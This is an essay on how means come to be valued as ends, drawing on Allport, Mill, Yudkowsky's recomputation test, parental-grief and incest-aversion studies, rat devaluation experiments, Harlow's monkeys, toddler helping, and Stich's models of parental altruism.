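Allport's examples come mostly from everyday life. A man who went to sea to earn a living still craves the sea after becoming a wealthy banker. A craftsman cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, although careful work now loses him money. A woman who never wanted her baby looks after him at first because she fears the neighbours and the law, but comes to love him so firmly that she stands by him when he becomes a criminal. The mother is a less clear example, because caring for the baby may have awakened an inherited disposition to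 love him, rather than turning her fear of the neighbours into love.

Allport also cites experiments. W. C. Olson put collodion, a solution that dries to a film, on rats' ears, which made the rats scratch and clean them. He repeated the treatment four days later, and from then on these rats made significantly more cleaning movements than untreated ones. A month after the start, the rats were still cleaning their ears a great deal, though a microscope showed no trace of irritation. This doesn't show that they wanted to scratch, and habit seems a better description. The same goes for rats that keep taking a long path after learning a shorter one, and for molluscs that go on burrowing for days in time with a tide that no longer reaches them.

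Some of the experiments on people come closer to desire. People remember a task better if an experimenter interrupts it than if they finish it, and they return to it even against considerable opposition. So people can develop an urge to finish even a trivial task for its own sake. But the urge ends when the task is done, whereas the sailor's craving may last all his life.

Allport thought that neuroses become autonomous too, and that exposing their roots seldom cures them. The writer W. E. Leonard could explain why a locomotive had once terrified him, but not why he was still afraid. Such cases are a reason for caution about proposals like the philosopher Richard Brandt's "cognitive psychotherapy", which would test whether desires survive repeated exposure to the facts. But Leonard's fear had never been a means to anything, so functional autonomy covers much more than former means.

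McDougall objected that if practised skills turned into drives, our most perfect skills ought to drive us hardest, yet adults rarely walk, talk or dress for the sake of it. Allport accepted this and amended his theory to say that only a skill still being perfected has driving force. A learner is eager to drive a car, while an experienced driver just wants to get somewhere. Art and scholarship are never complete, so they can motivate a person for life. The amendment explains why most means never come to be valued for themselves, which Mill could not explain. It fits the craftsman well, and perhaps the miser, for whom no sum is ever the last, but not the sailor, who isn't trying to perfect anything.

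### Hidden rewards

A sceptic may suspect that a new reward has replaced the old one unnoticed. Perhaps the craftsman would be ashamed of shoddy work, and the sailor really misses excitement. Allport discussed a behaviourist version of this suspicion, in which an angler wants to go fishing again on balmy June days because his earlier trips took place in such weather. He replied that people's interests also determine which cues they respond to. A keen angler, for example, looks up the forecast. This is a fair reply about the weather, but it does not rule out shame or excitement as the new reward.

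Brunero's paper on altruism suggests a better reply. Sober and Wilson imagine a heroin addict who helps people only because helping gets him heroin. The addict is plainly not an altruist, and they think the same of anyone who helps only for a warm feeling. Brunero objects that this comparison treats two different relations as one. Alice wants her father to be healthy because she believes that his health will make her mother happy. Barry also wants his father to be healthy, and the desire itself gives him a warm feeling. He need not have any belief about this connection, and he isn't treating his father's health as a means.

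If the craftsman is ashamed of a bad joint because he cares about joints, his shame is an effect of that desire, and the desire can be final even if the shame helps to sustain it. But if the sailor wants excitement and believes that the sea will provide it, the sea is still a means, and motor racing might satisfy him just as well. The fact that caring about joints feels good doesn't show that the craftsman wants to go on caring for the sake of that feeling, though some people may well have desires of this kind about their own desires.

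### Means-ends fusion

More recent work treats the difference between means and ends as a matter of degree. In *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018) call motivation intrinsic when a person sees an activity as its own end. They explain this as "means-ends fusion", in which the person no longer experiences the activity and its goal as separate. In *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, Fishbach and Woolley apply the idea to jobs and argue that fusion makes work more interesting and enjoyable.

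Kruglanski and colleagues list four things that produce fusion: repeated pairing of the activity with the goal, a unique connection between the two, a perceived similarity, and a short delay before the goal is reached. Suppose someone runs to relieve stress. Every run brings relief, nothing else does, the steady rhythm itself feels calm, and the relief comes during the run. The theory predicts a good deal of fusion in this case and less for someone who runs to lower their cholesterol and sees no result until the next blood test.

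Repeated pairing is essentially Mill's association, and the other factors help to explain why people don't come to love car doors. Money is harder to explain with these factors. Mill thought that people come to love money, power and fame so intensely because these help them get almost everything else they want. B. F. Skinner, the behaviourist, similarly argued that a reward paired with many others stops depending on the need for any one of them. But if a unique connection between a means and an end promotes fusion, a means that serves every purpose should fuse poorly with each. Perhaps the love of money develops in more than one way, or perhaps uniqueness matters less for money than for activities such as running.

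An activity that is fused with its benefits need not have started as a means to them. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time Culture and Goal Domains*, a study of why people abandon their goals, describes intrinsic motivation as pursuit whose benefits a person cannot separate from the pursuit itself, either mentally or in time. The benefits still exist, so if a runner loses interest once running stops relieving stress, then running was a means that felt like an end. Someone who loved running from the first day is also intrinsically motivated, although running was never a means for them.

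So an experiment could show that quick rewards make a task more enjoyable without showing that participants had acquired a new final desire. To show that they had, the experimenter would have to stop the reward, make sure participants knew it would not return, and find that they still chose the task. Allport reports a similar case from industry, in which workers sped up when their employers offered special incentives and kept up the pace after the incentives ended. But they may simply have got used to working fast.

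### A saver who does not stop

A woman loses her job at thirty and nearly loses her flat. She starts saving so this can't happen again, and decides two years' expenses will be enough. At sixty she has ten years' expenses in the bank and a good pension, and she still saves a fifth of her income.

An expected utility calculation shows how little her wish for security can now explain her saving. Suppose security for life is worth 1 to her, and she thinks she already has a 0.999 chance of it. Another year of saving might raise that chance to 0.9995, a gain worth 0.0005. If the holiday she gives up is worth 0.01 on the same scale, it is worth twenty times as much as the extra security, so someone who wanted money solely for security would take the holiday.

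These have to be her own estimates, though. If she distrusts the pension fund and puts her chance of security at only 0.9, raising it to 0.95 is worth 0.05, and on that estimate she is right to save. Money is then still a means for her, even if she seldom thinks about the reason. If instead the bank moves the money automatically each month, and she would not bother to restart the transfer if it failed, her saving is a habit. She may also have begun to save for her nephew, in which case money is still a means, but to a new end.

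But suppose she has no such purpose or fears. She likes to see the balance grow, she would restart the transfer at once, and she is reluctant to spend the money even on things she wants. Her desire to have money then looks like a former means. If she would not want a balance that she could never spend or leave to anyone, however, she may want the freedom that money gives her, which is broader than security but still distinct from money.

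### Money as a tool and as a drug

The saver is a clear example only if money has no appeal apart from its uses. Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, argue that it does have such appeal. Money has existed for only about three thousand years, too short a time for people to have evolved an instinct for it, yet it motivates them powerfully. Under their Tool Theory, people want money only for what they can exchange it for. Under their Drug Theory, money acts on older appetites without providing what those appetites evolved to secure. Saccharin does this to the taste for sugar, and a cardboard disc does it to male grayling butterflies, which pursue it as if it were a female. Lea and Webley call money a "cognitive drug" because it works through what people know and understand.

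They think we need both theories, and suggest two appetites that money might exploit. One is for trade, which could have evolved because our ancestors gained from exchanging favours with people outside the family. The other is children's pleasure in playing with small objects. They classify functional autonomy as a Drug Theory because money presumably affects the brain in the same way as the comforts it buys.

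Not all of Lea and Webley's evidence bears on whether people want money for itself. People often attend more to the number of pounds they have than to what those pounds will buy after inflation, but this may only show that they use money badly as a tool. Stories of people who cling to worthless old currency are more relevant, but anecdotal. In a brain-imaging study by McClure and colleagues, immediate monetary rewards stimulated areas that researchers associate with immediate reward, even though the payments were tokens for an online bookshop and participants had to wait days for anything they bought. Lea and Webley take this as evidence against a pure Tool Theory. But someone who wanted the tokens only for the books might also feel pleased immediately on learning that the books were coming.

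Several commentators were unconvinced by the distinction between money as a tool and money as a drug. *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006) objects that the distinction is too blunt to tell us much about money, since it is ambiguous even when applied to sex, food and drugs. Walsh (2006) complains that it leaves no room for valuing money rationally other than as a means. This objection is a good reason not to conclude that savers are irrational just because money is called a drug.

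The psychiatrist George Ainslie accepts that people value money beyond its uses, but in his commentary on the article he asks what a liking for play or trade has to do with ignoring inflation. He proposes instead that pleasant emotions fade into daydreams if we indulge them at will, so we tie them to rare, hard-won occasions. Money suits this purpose because everyone competes for it. He notes that income can lose this appeal when it becomes predictable, even though it buys as much as before. On this view, the saver may be after a small thrill each time the balance rises, and should eventually get bored if it rises by the same amount every month.

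If Lea and Webley are right about play, the miser is a doubtful example of someone who came to value a means for itself. He may have enjoyed handling coins before he learned that money buys things, so he may never have wanted money solely as a means. His hoarding would then come from that early liking, which lasted after he stopped wanting money for what it could buy. The same doubt applies to the investor who came to love coin collecting.

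The older appetite might instead take hold later, after years of earning have kept a person in constant contact with money. The three conditions would then be met because earning a living had introduced the person to something they were apt to like, not because value had passed from the goods to the money, as Mill supposed. Allport's student, who picks a course because it meets at a convenient hour and remains absorbed in the subject for life, may be similar. This may even be the usual route if people learn most of their values from innate rewards, as some theories hold. It still seems best to count such desires as former means, since the conditions concern what people wanted and why, and few of us can remember how a liking took hold.

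### Does "terminal" only mean "first"?

All of this assumes that wanting something as a means really differs from wanting it as an end. The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts this, and offers an analogy with genes. Suppose we divided genes into instrumental ones, which help an organism to reproduce, and terminal ones, which it passes on for their own sake. The genes for chlorophyll would look terminal, because plants hardly ever modify them and other genes have evolved to work with them. But they simply came earlier, and so much now depends on them that they are hard to replace without breaking something else.

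Ngo thinks human values develop in much the same way. A child begins with a few values and finds strategies for satisfying them. These strategies crystallise into values, and the child then finds strategies for satisfying those. We could describe the result by which goals have power over others and which are easiest to replace. "Terminal" would then mark only the values that came first, and there would be no point at which a means became an end.

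This is a plausible description of how some values grow, since the saver's desire surely did not become final on a particular day. The description also helps explain why a former means can be so hard to give up, because a miser's routines, friendships and self-respect may all have formed around his thrift.

But a desire's age doesn't determine whether it depends on a belief. A toddler who wants a chair moved so that she can reach the biscuits will lose that desire when the biscuits are gone. Someone who starts collecting coins at fifty may still love it after learning that the coins are worthless. An instrumental desire depends on a belief about what it will achieve, and the analogy leaves this out because genes have no beliefs. The dependence matters in practice because beliefs can be false. Liking the taste of oranges can't be mistaken in this way, but someone who takes vitamin pills solely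 for their health is mistaken if the pills do nothing, and we can correct the mistake by telling them so.

Ngo's picture also fits some lives badly. Many people do a job for forty years without growing to love it, and others love dancing the first time they try it, even though they had no particular purpose in trying. Ngo could answer that only some strategies crystallise. He would then have to explain how those strategies differ from the rest, and the obvious answer is that people still want them after the original reason has gone.

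## How experiments tell a motive from an evolutionary function

An instrumental desire should change when the belief behind it changes, but an evolutionary function does not depend on anyone's beliefs. Yudkowsky bases a test on this difference. We can expect a brain to redo its own calculations when circumstances change, but learning something new won't make a person recalculate a response that natural selection fixed over thousands of generations. The taste for sugar, for example, doesn't switch off when sugar becomes harmful.

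### Rude managers

Yudkowsky's example is the claim that managers are rude to subordinates "to signal their higher status", which could mean two things.

Rudeness could be an adaptation. Ancestors who were rude in the right company may have gained by looking important, and managers may have inherited the tendency without wanting status when they shout. In that case, high-status men might be ruder to other men when more attractive women are watching, without knowing it. People might also be just as rude, or ruder, when they post anonymously online, although nobody can think more highly of them for it.

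Or it could mean that managers want status and use rudeness to get it, knowingly or not. If so, the style of rudeness should vary between cultures, as clothes and jewellery do, because an insult that impresses people in one culture would look ridiculous in another. Managers should also be rudest in front of the people they most want to impress.

Some of these predictions separate the hypotheses better than others. A manager may want to impress attractive women more than anyone else, so extra rudeness in front of them fits both hypotheses. Inherited mechanisms also respond to circumstances, as the plankton respond to light, so we can't infer a motive just because behaviour varies sensibly with the situation. Anonymity is a better test because the manager knows he can't gain any status, but the provocation is unchanged.

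In what we can call the *recomputation test*, the experimenter removes the supposed payoff, makes sure the person knows it is gone, and leaves unchanged any cue that might trigger an inherited response. Contraception comes close to meeting these requirements, because a couple using it know they are very unlikely to conceive, and sex feels much the same.

The economist Robin Hanson, whose writing on signalling prompted Yudkowsky's argument, agreed that the distinction makes sense but thought it less useful than Yudkowsky did. He replied that most of what we do probably draws on a mix of inherited strategies, conscious calculation and unconscious calculation. In his view, we often want to discuss a strategy without knowing how much each contributes, so we need general words that leave this open, and we would probably use those words most.

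Yudkowsky answered that he would rather keep two separate hypotheses in mind than one vague one. If he had to use a single word, he would say that rudeness is "optimised" to signal status, but nobody could predict from this whether anonymity makes people more or less rude. Hanson pointed out that wanting to tell the hypotheses apart does not supply the evidence to do so. Yudkowsky agreed, but said he could keep them separate in his mind without such evidence.

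Hanson is probably right that mixtures of inherited tendencies and learned strategies are common. A manager may have inherited his temper and learned whom he can safely shout at. Experiments can still test for such a mixture. If rudeness is partly a strategy, removing the audience should reduce it without ending it, and the size of the drop roughly indicates how much the strategy contributes. The test is harder to interpret when a single feeling, such as a fear of heights, depends partly on what the person believes.

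### Grief for children of different ages

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for his distinction is a study of parental grief, *Human Grief* (Crawford, Salter and Jang, 1989). Canadian adults compared imagined deaths of sons and daughters of different ages, two at a time, and said which would cause parents more intense grief. A statistical method devised by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone turns such choices into a scale. The more often people choose the death of a ten-year-old over that of a baby, the further apart the two ages are on the scale.

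The researchers compared the ratings with *reproductive value*, which is roughly the number of children a person of a given age can still expect to have. It rises during childhood because a baby may die before growing up. Suppose a newborn in a hunter-gatherer group has a 0.6 chance of reaching fifteen, and a fifteen-year-old can expect to have five children. The newborn's reproductive value is 0.6 × 5 = 3, and the fifteen-year-old's is 5. In a rich country, the chance of reaching fifteen might be 0.99 and the expected number of children two, which gives 1.98 for the newborn and 2 for the fifteen-year-old. Reproductive value therefore rises steeply during childhood in the hunter-gatherer group but hardly at all in the rich country, and it later falls in both as people have fewer fertile years left.

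The Canadians' ratings rose until just before adolescence and then fell. Crawford and colleagues found that the ratings followed reproductive value more closely than they followed age. The ratings also matched the reproductive values of women among the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people of southern Africa, better than those of British Columbians. Yudkowsky's *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment* gives the correlations as 0.64 for Canadian reproductive values and 0.92 for !Kung ones. He concludes that parental grief is not even subconsciously about reproductive value, because otherwise it would have adjusted to Canadian conditions. In his view, parents care about children for the children's own sake, and evolution explains why such parents exist.

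The correlation of 0.92 is less impressive than it looks, because it was calculated over only ten data points, one for each of ten ages ranging from one day to fifty years. Each point pairs the average grief score for an age with the reproductive value at that age. Yudkowsky reports the correlation with N = 221, which suggests that it was calculated over 221 people, and another account of the paper gives 436 participants. A larger sample of Canadians would make the average grief scores more precise but would not add data points.

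If we treat these as ten independent observations, the usual 95% interval is about 0.69 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.92 and roughly zero to 0.9 for a correlation of 0.64, so the intervals overlap considerably. Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because the observations aren't independent. Grief and reproductive value at age ten are both bound to be similar to their values at thirteen. Two smooth curves that both rise and then fall will usually correlate strongly, whatever produced them. Parents' attachment to a child might also follow such a curve, if they grow closer to children as they get to know them and then less close as the children leave home.

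Using the !Kung to represent our ancestors is also a problem because they are only one population. Volk and Atkinson (2013), in *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation*, stress that humans evolved in many different places and periods, so researchers often need to survey many populations before they can draw sound conclusions.

Participants also imagined other people's grief, so their answers may reflect common opinions about which deaths are saddest. Yudkowsky partly answers this objection when he argues that imagining a loss makes parents guard against it, whereas grief comes too late to save the child. Long mourning may even have lowered ancestors' fitness, which suggests that selection favoured the dread of losing a child more than the grief itself. That would justify studying what parents imagine about their own children, but participants in this study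 judged how parents in general would feel.

### Does the grief study test motives?

Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's conclusion would not follow even if grief does match !Kung reproductive values. Parents might care about children neither purely for the children's own sake nor purely for their reproductive value. Their failure to adjust to modern birth rates rules out only the view that they track reproductive value accurately. Parents might also unconsciously want grandchildren and love their children as a means to that end, while misjudging their chances by using assumptions that suited hunter-gatherers.

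The study can't rule this out because nobody tried to correct the false belief. A better test would vary a child's prospects of reproducing while holding age constant. Yudkowsky mentions a suitable case when he says he would be very disturbed to learn that parents in general showed no grief for a child they believed to be sterile. Parents go on loving children they know are infertile, which we wouldn't expect if they loved children only as a means to grandchildren. Many people also love adopted children who they know carry none of their genes. These facts are better evidence about motives than the correlation of 0.92.

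Studies of bereaved parents don't settle whether the imagined curve is accurate. In *When a child dies*, Littlefield and Rushton (1986) studied 263 bereaved parents and found that mothers grieved more than fathers and that parents grieved more for healthy children than for unhealthy ones. But as Crawford and colleagues acknowledge, these parents did not grieve more for older children. A Lumen Learning textbook reports that John Archer (1999) did find that grief rose with the child's age until seventeen and then fell. Archer attributed this to a younger mother's better chance of having another child. This explanation is also evolutionary, but it concerns the mother's remaining fertility rather than the child's, and the two usually change together.

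*Couples at risk following the death of their child* (Wijngaards-de Meij, Stroebe and colleagues, 2005), a study of 219 couples, found that the child's age, the cause and unexpectedness of the death, and the number of remaining children were among the main predictors of grief. Parents might also grieve less for unhealthy children because the death is less unexpected. *Grieving Together*, a study of 229 couples, found that parents who had expected the death grieved less six months afterward. A long illness lowers a child's reproductive value and gives parents time to prepare, so we can't tell from greater grief for healthy children which of these matters.

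Comparisons between adult children have a similar problem. *Parents' responses to the death of adult children from accidents and cancer* found that parents who had lost a child to cancer tended to feel the loss less painfully than parents who had lost one in a traffic accident. But the children who died of cancer were mostly middle-aged and those who died in accidents were mostly young adults, so the cause of death and the child's age varied together.

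The age pattern also has explanations that don't involve genes. *Do Social Timing and Gender Matter to Parental Depression*, a study of bereaved parents in China, starts from the idea that what parents and children do for each other changes over a lifetime. Parents invest money and affection in young children and expect support from them later, so the meaning of a loss depends on when it happens. If parents grieve partly for the support they would have had in old age, their attachment may be partly instrumental to their own security rather than to fitness.

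Segal and Bouchard (1993), in *Grief Intensity Following the Loss of a Twin and Other Relatives*, found that surviving identical twins rated their grief higher than surviving fraternal twins did. A biologist would predict this, since identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. But a bereaved twin need not have been thinking about genes. Identical twins are often closer companions, and the inherited mechanism may respond to that closeness as a cue.

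### Siblings and shared childhoods

Sexual aversion between siblings makes a better case study because researchers can separate its function from the cue that produces it. Children of close relatives more often inherit two copies of a harmful gene, so selection should have favoured people who avoided sex with their siblings. People cannot see genes, so the aversion has to depend on a cue they can detect. In 1891 the anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people develop a sexual aversion to those they grew up with.

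In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) tested two cues that people might use to recognize siblings. An older child can see their mother caring for a newborn, which is very good evidence that the baby is a sibling. The younger child could not have seen this happen with the older one, and has to rely on other cues, such as how many years they live together. The researchers asked people about their childhoods, how disgusting they found the thought of sex with a sibling, how wrong they thought incest was for others, and how much they did for their siblings.

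People who had seen their sibling as a newborn with their mother showed strong aversion to incest with the sibling and high generosity toward them, however long the two had lived together. Among the others, both were higher the longer they had lived with the sibling. This pattern is hard to explain if people simply learn a rule against incest, since a rule would apply equally to older and younger siblings.

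An earlier study by the same team (2003) tests recomputation more directly. The longer people had lived with other children while growing up, the more strongly they condemned sibling incest, even when those children were not related to them. Once the researchers controlled for years of living together, people's beliefs about who was related to whom made no difference. If the aversion were a means of avoiding inbreeding, it should have depended on those beliefs.

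A harsher test comes from Taiwan, where some parents once adopted a baby girl and raised her with their son so that the two could marry. Everyone knew that the children were not related by blood, and the family wanted the marriage to succeed. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who met as adults, though poor treatment of the adopted girls might explain some of this. Children who grew up in the same group on an Israeli kibbutz also almost never married each other, but Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai reported in 2009 that many former members remembered being attracted to one another.

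People often give inbreeding as their reason for condemning incest. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told students about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception and come to no harm. Many students objected that a child might have a genetic disorder. When the interviewer reminded them about the contraception, most dropped that reason but still thought the act wrong. They had offered the function of the aversion as though it were their motive. But Edward Royzman and colleagues found in 2015 that many people do not believe such a couple would come to no harm, and anyone who doubts this still has their reason for objecting. Experimenters therefore need to check whether participants believe what they are told.

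### Rats and worthless rewards

Experimenters can't ask rats what they believe, so they need other ways to identify instrumental behaviour. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a standard method in 1981. They gave hungry rats one kind of food for pressing a lever and another kind for free. They then taught each rat to dislike one of the foods by giving it an injection that made it ill after eating that food. When the rats next had access to the lever, those that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free food.

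No food arrived during this final session, so the rats could not learn by trial and error that pressing now led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they already knew, that pressing produced a certain food and that the food was no longer worth having. Feeling ill would not explain the difference between the groups, because both had been ill.

This procedure changes how much the animal wants the outcome, written U in decision theory. In a companion procedure, the experimenter changes the probability instead, by delivering food just as often whether or not the rat presses. Rats then press less, as we would expect from the penicillin example. Dickinson regards an action as goal-directed only if it depends on both the animal's desire for the outcome and its knowledge that the action produces it.

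Practice can remove this sensitivity. In 1982 Adams reported that rats trained with a hundred rewarded presses pressed less once the food was spoiled, but rats trained with five hundred kept pressing much as before. The usual interpretation is that the sight of the lever now triggered the movement directly, as a habit, without the rats valuing the pressing itself.

Researchers have found it hard to reproduce the effect of long practice in people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that volunteers who had trained for three days kept pressing a button for a snack they no longer wanted. But in 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts to produce such habits. People may repeat actions far more often in ordinary life than they can in a laboratory.

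An animal may also fail to adjust because it hasn't learned that the outcome is now worth less. Bernard Balleine (1992) trained hungry rats to press a lever for a new food, then tested them when they were full from eating other food. They kept pressing at their old rate unless they had previously tasted the new food when they weren't hungry. An experimenter who hadn't given them that experience might have concluded that they were pressing from habit, when in fact they didn't know they would enjoy the food less when full.

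So behaviour that outlasts its payoff could be a habit or depend on an outdated belief. To rule out habit, we can block the usual route and see whether the person tries another, since a habit is tied to a familiar movement, whereas a desire can lead someone to try something new. The saver's cancelled bank transfer is such a test. The widower who sets two places at the table would probably fail a similar test, because he would not go out to buy a second plate if he had only one.

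### Two histories with one result

Even a perfect recomputation test cannot distinguish an evolved end from a former means that has become an end. If a person knows that the payoff has gone, finds new ways to pursue the object, and has no other purpose in pursuing it, the desire is final. Parental love would pass this test, and so would a miser's love of money. Both would survive the loss of the payoff, because an evolved end never depended on a belief about fitness and a former means no longer depends on the belief that first produced it. Allport called this persistence functional autonomy in motives that people acquired during their own lives.

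The use of contraception can show that people do not want sex only as a means to children, but not that they never did. Showing that would require evidence about how the desire developed. For one person's love of coins or golf, the evidence might come from diaries, people who knew them at the time, or researchers who questioned them before the desire changed.

A desire that nearly everyone has is not necessarily innate, because people everywhere could learn it from the same experience. Every baby depends on someone for food, so every baby might come to love that person because of the food. Love of the mother would then be universal and still be a former means, or something close to one.

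### Harlow's cloth and wire mothers

In the 1950s, behaviourists held that the mother becomes attractive to the baby because she is present whenever its hunger stops, and many psychoanalysts also traced love of the mother to feeding. Harry Harlow tested this idea on infant rhesus monkeys and reported the results in *The Nature of Love* (1958).

Harlow took the monkeys from their mothers within hours of birth and gave each of them two artificial mothers, one a wire frame and the other a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth. The cloth mother held the milk bottle for four of the monkeys, and the wire mother held it for another four. Both groups drank about the same amount and gained weight at the same rate.

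All eight monkeys spent far more time clinging to the cloth mother than to the wire one. If infants come to love whatever feeds them, the second group, which the wire mother fed, should have preferred her. These monkeys went to her to drink and then returned to the cloth mother. Over the following weeks they spent less time with the wire mother and more with the cloth one, although each feed was another chance to associate the wire mother with food. When Harlow frightened monkeys with a mechanical teddy bear that beat a drum, they ran to the cloth mother whichever one had fed them.

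Harlow separated food from softness from the start and watched which one produced the attachment. His results therefore concern the origin of the desire, whereas a recomputation test would have removed a reward from monkeys that were already attached to their mothers. Nobody could ethically raise human babies this way, but observation also suggests that their attachment does not come mainly from being fed. Rudolph Schaffer and Peggy Emerson followed sixty babies in Glasgow and reported in 1964 that many were most attached to someone other than the person who usually fed them.

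The monkeys' attachment did not begin as a means to milk, but it might still have been a means to comfort. Harlow's results can't rule out that a frightened monkey wanted only to stop feeling afraid, and clung to the cloth because doing so calmed it. The results also show that the monkeys inherited little more than a readiness to attach to something soft, since a block of wood in a towel was enough to satisfy them. In the wild, the soft thing would nearly always have been their mother.

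### Early helping

Experiments can separate food from other rewards fairly easily. It is harder to find out whether concern for other people begins as a means of getting rewards, because adults start praising children before the children can talk. One approach is to study children so young that they have had little time to learn that kindness is rewarded.

Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2006) tested 24 children aged 18 months. An adult dropped a clothes peg and tried and failed to reach it, or walked into a cupboard door with his hands full. In control trials, he threw the peg down on purpose. Of the 24 children, 22 helped at least once, and they helped more often when the adult seemed to need help. They usually acted within seconds, before he had asked for anything, and he neither thanked nor rewarded them.

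Children who help without a reward in the laboratory may still expect one, or earlier rewards may have played a part. So Warneken and Tomasello (2008) gave some twenty-month-olds a toy each time they helped, and later stopped. These children then helped less than children who had never received anything. This is hard to reconcile with the view that toddlers help for toys, because the unrewarded children should have been the first to lose interest. Toddlers may still help for company or approval.

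Robert Hepach and colleagues (2012) tested whether toddlers want to be the one who helps. They measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal, while an adult struggled to reach something. The children's pupils shrank whether they or somebody else helped the adult, but stayed wide if nobody did. A child who wanted only praise should have been less content when somebody else helped. Relief at the end of an upsetting scene would also explain the result, a possibility that Batson's experiments on adults were designed to exclude.

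These findings don't rule out that helping began as a means to something else, since children can learn a lot at home in eighteen months. Audun Dahl and colleagues (2017) found that encouragement and praise made infants of around one year more likely to help. Children may first help for the sake of praise and later come to care about helping, or they may learn from praise how to act on a concern they already have.

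Evidence from younger infants once seemed likely to settle the question. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Given a choice between the two characters, fourteen of sixteen ten-month-olds and all twelve six-month-olds reached for the helper. Babies that young are very unlikely to have worked out that knowing helpful people would benefit them.

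The ManyBabies consortium, a network of infant laboratories that run the same study together, has since repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues published the results in 2025. Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, and the analysis included 567 of them. The helper was chosen by 49.34%, which is no better than chance. In a comparison condition where the characters pushed an object without eyes, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up, which also did not differ reliably from chance.

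The replication seriously weakens the case that infants prefer helpers in their first year, at least as this experiment measures it. But it does not show that people learn to like helpers because helpers are useful. Sexual desire appears long after infancy and is still a very good candidate for an evolved end. Early appearance does not prove that a preference is inherited either, since newborns prefer their mother's voice, which they have already heard in the womb. Preferring a helpful character also differs from wanting to help, so even a successful replication would have provided little evidence about whether toddlers pick up clothes pegs for the sake of the person who dropped them.

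The table matches each kind of test with the question it can answer.

| Test | Example | Question it helps to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the payoff and make sure the person knows | Contraception; Julie and Mark; spoiled food for rats | Does the person want this only as a means to that payoff? | Whether it is a habit or serves another purpose, and how it began |
| Block the usual route | The saver's cancelled bank transfer | Is it a desire or only a habit? | Whether the desire is final |
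| Compare the strength of a feeling with ancestral conditions | Grief and !Kung reproductive value; grief of identical twins | Did the feeling serve ancestors' fitness? | What the person wants |
| Separate an inherited cue from the fact it used to indicate | Unrelated children who grow up together | Does the feeling follow the cue or the person's beliefs? | Whether the cue worked in the same way among ancestors |
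| Separate possible rewards from birth | Cloth and wire mothers | Did the attachment begin as a means to a particular reward? | Whether it was a means to something else, such as comfort |
| Study children before they have had much time to learn | Toddlers who help; infants who choose between characters | Could the desire have begun as a means? | Whether early praise played a part, and whether a late desire is inherited |

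## Values that fit both classes or neither

Parental love is an evolved end only if parents want their children's good for its own sake rather than for their own comfort. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson compare three possibilities in *Unto Others* (1998). Parents might care only about the child's welfare. They might instead care only about their own pleasure and pain, but feel pleasure when the child thrives and pain when the child is ill. They might also have both motives, and in all three cases they would feed the baby.

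If parents care only about their own pleasure and pain, the wish to help one's child is an instrumental desire that spread because it served fitness. It would then be neither an evolved end nor a former means, because both are final desires.

### Three models of a parent

Stich works these possibilities out in detail. In each of his models, a parent notices that the child needs help, works out which action would help most, and therefore wants to do it. The models differ in why the parent wants to help at all:

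- In the altruistic model, the desire to do whatever helps the child most is final.
- In future-pain hedonism, the parent's final desire is for as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. She believes that she will feel bad later if she doesn't help, so she wants to help.
- In current-pain hedonism, the child's need already makes the parent feel bad. She knows what is causing the feeling and believes that it will stop if she helps.

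Sober and Wilson think selection would probably have favoured altruistic parents over purely hedonistic ones, because altruism would have produced care more reliably. They see no reason to think altruism would have used more energy or been less likely to arise.

Stich rejects most of Sober and Wilson's reasons for thinking that evolution would make parents altruists rather than hedonists. They point out that a hedonistic parent's pain will not always match the child's need, and that it has to be strong enough to outweigh the pleasures of ice cream or a massage. Stich replies that fear has the same problem, since the sight of a tiger must frighten us far more than the thought of stubbing a toe as we run away, and fear evolved anyway. The philosopher Edouard Machery adds that altruists have other final desires too, so their wish to help the child also has to be strong enough to outweigh those.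 Sober and Wilson also argue that two motives are safer than one, just as engineers build backup systems. But backups use resources, and people have only one heart and one liver.

Stich takes their remaining argument much more seriously. Suppose a father gets up at three every morning to rock a baby with colic, and feels no better for it. If he does it only to relieve his own distress, he should learn from experience to stay in bed. An altruistic father would learn only that rocking doesn't help, and would try something else. Stich points out that the hedonist might also blame the rocking and go on believing that real help would make him feel better. But this is a factual belief, which bad luck, misleading evidence or a silly theory could destroy. Without it, the father would stop looking after the baby except by accident. A final desire for the child's good avoids this danger because it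 doesn't depend on such a belief.

### A belief that evidence cannot remove

Stich calls this argument powerful and original, but he finds a gap in it, because some mental states that work like beliefs do not respond to evidence. According to Noam Chomsky and his followers, speakers follow rules of grammar that they cannot state, and holding a mistaken theory of grammar does not change how they speak. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke think that infants have innate assumptions about physical objects, and that these assumptions still affect people's judgments after they have learned better physics. Stich calls such states "sub-doxastic", meaning below the level of belief.

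Suppose that "if I don't help my child, I will feel bad" is a state of this kind. Bad nights with the child could not remove it, so a hedonistic parent would be as dependable as an altruistic one, and natural selection would not favor altruism for its reliability. Stich concludes only that Sober and Wilson's argument cannot rule out that parents are hedonists.

His objection is also a problem for defining an instrumental desire as one that depends on a belief. If a belief has to be open to evidence, this parent's desire to help counts as final, although she helps only to spare herself pain. That seems wrong, and Stich thinks it more natural to call the desire instrumental, since she has it only because of something else she wants. We should therefore read "belief" broadly, to include any state that connects the two desires by representing one thing as leading to another.

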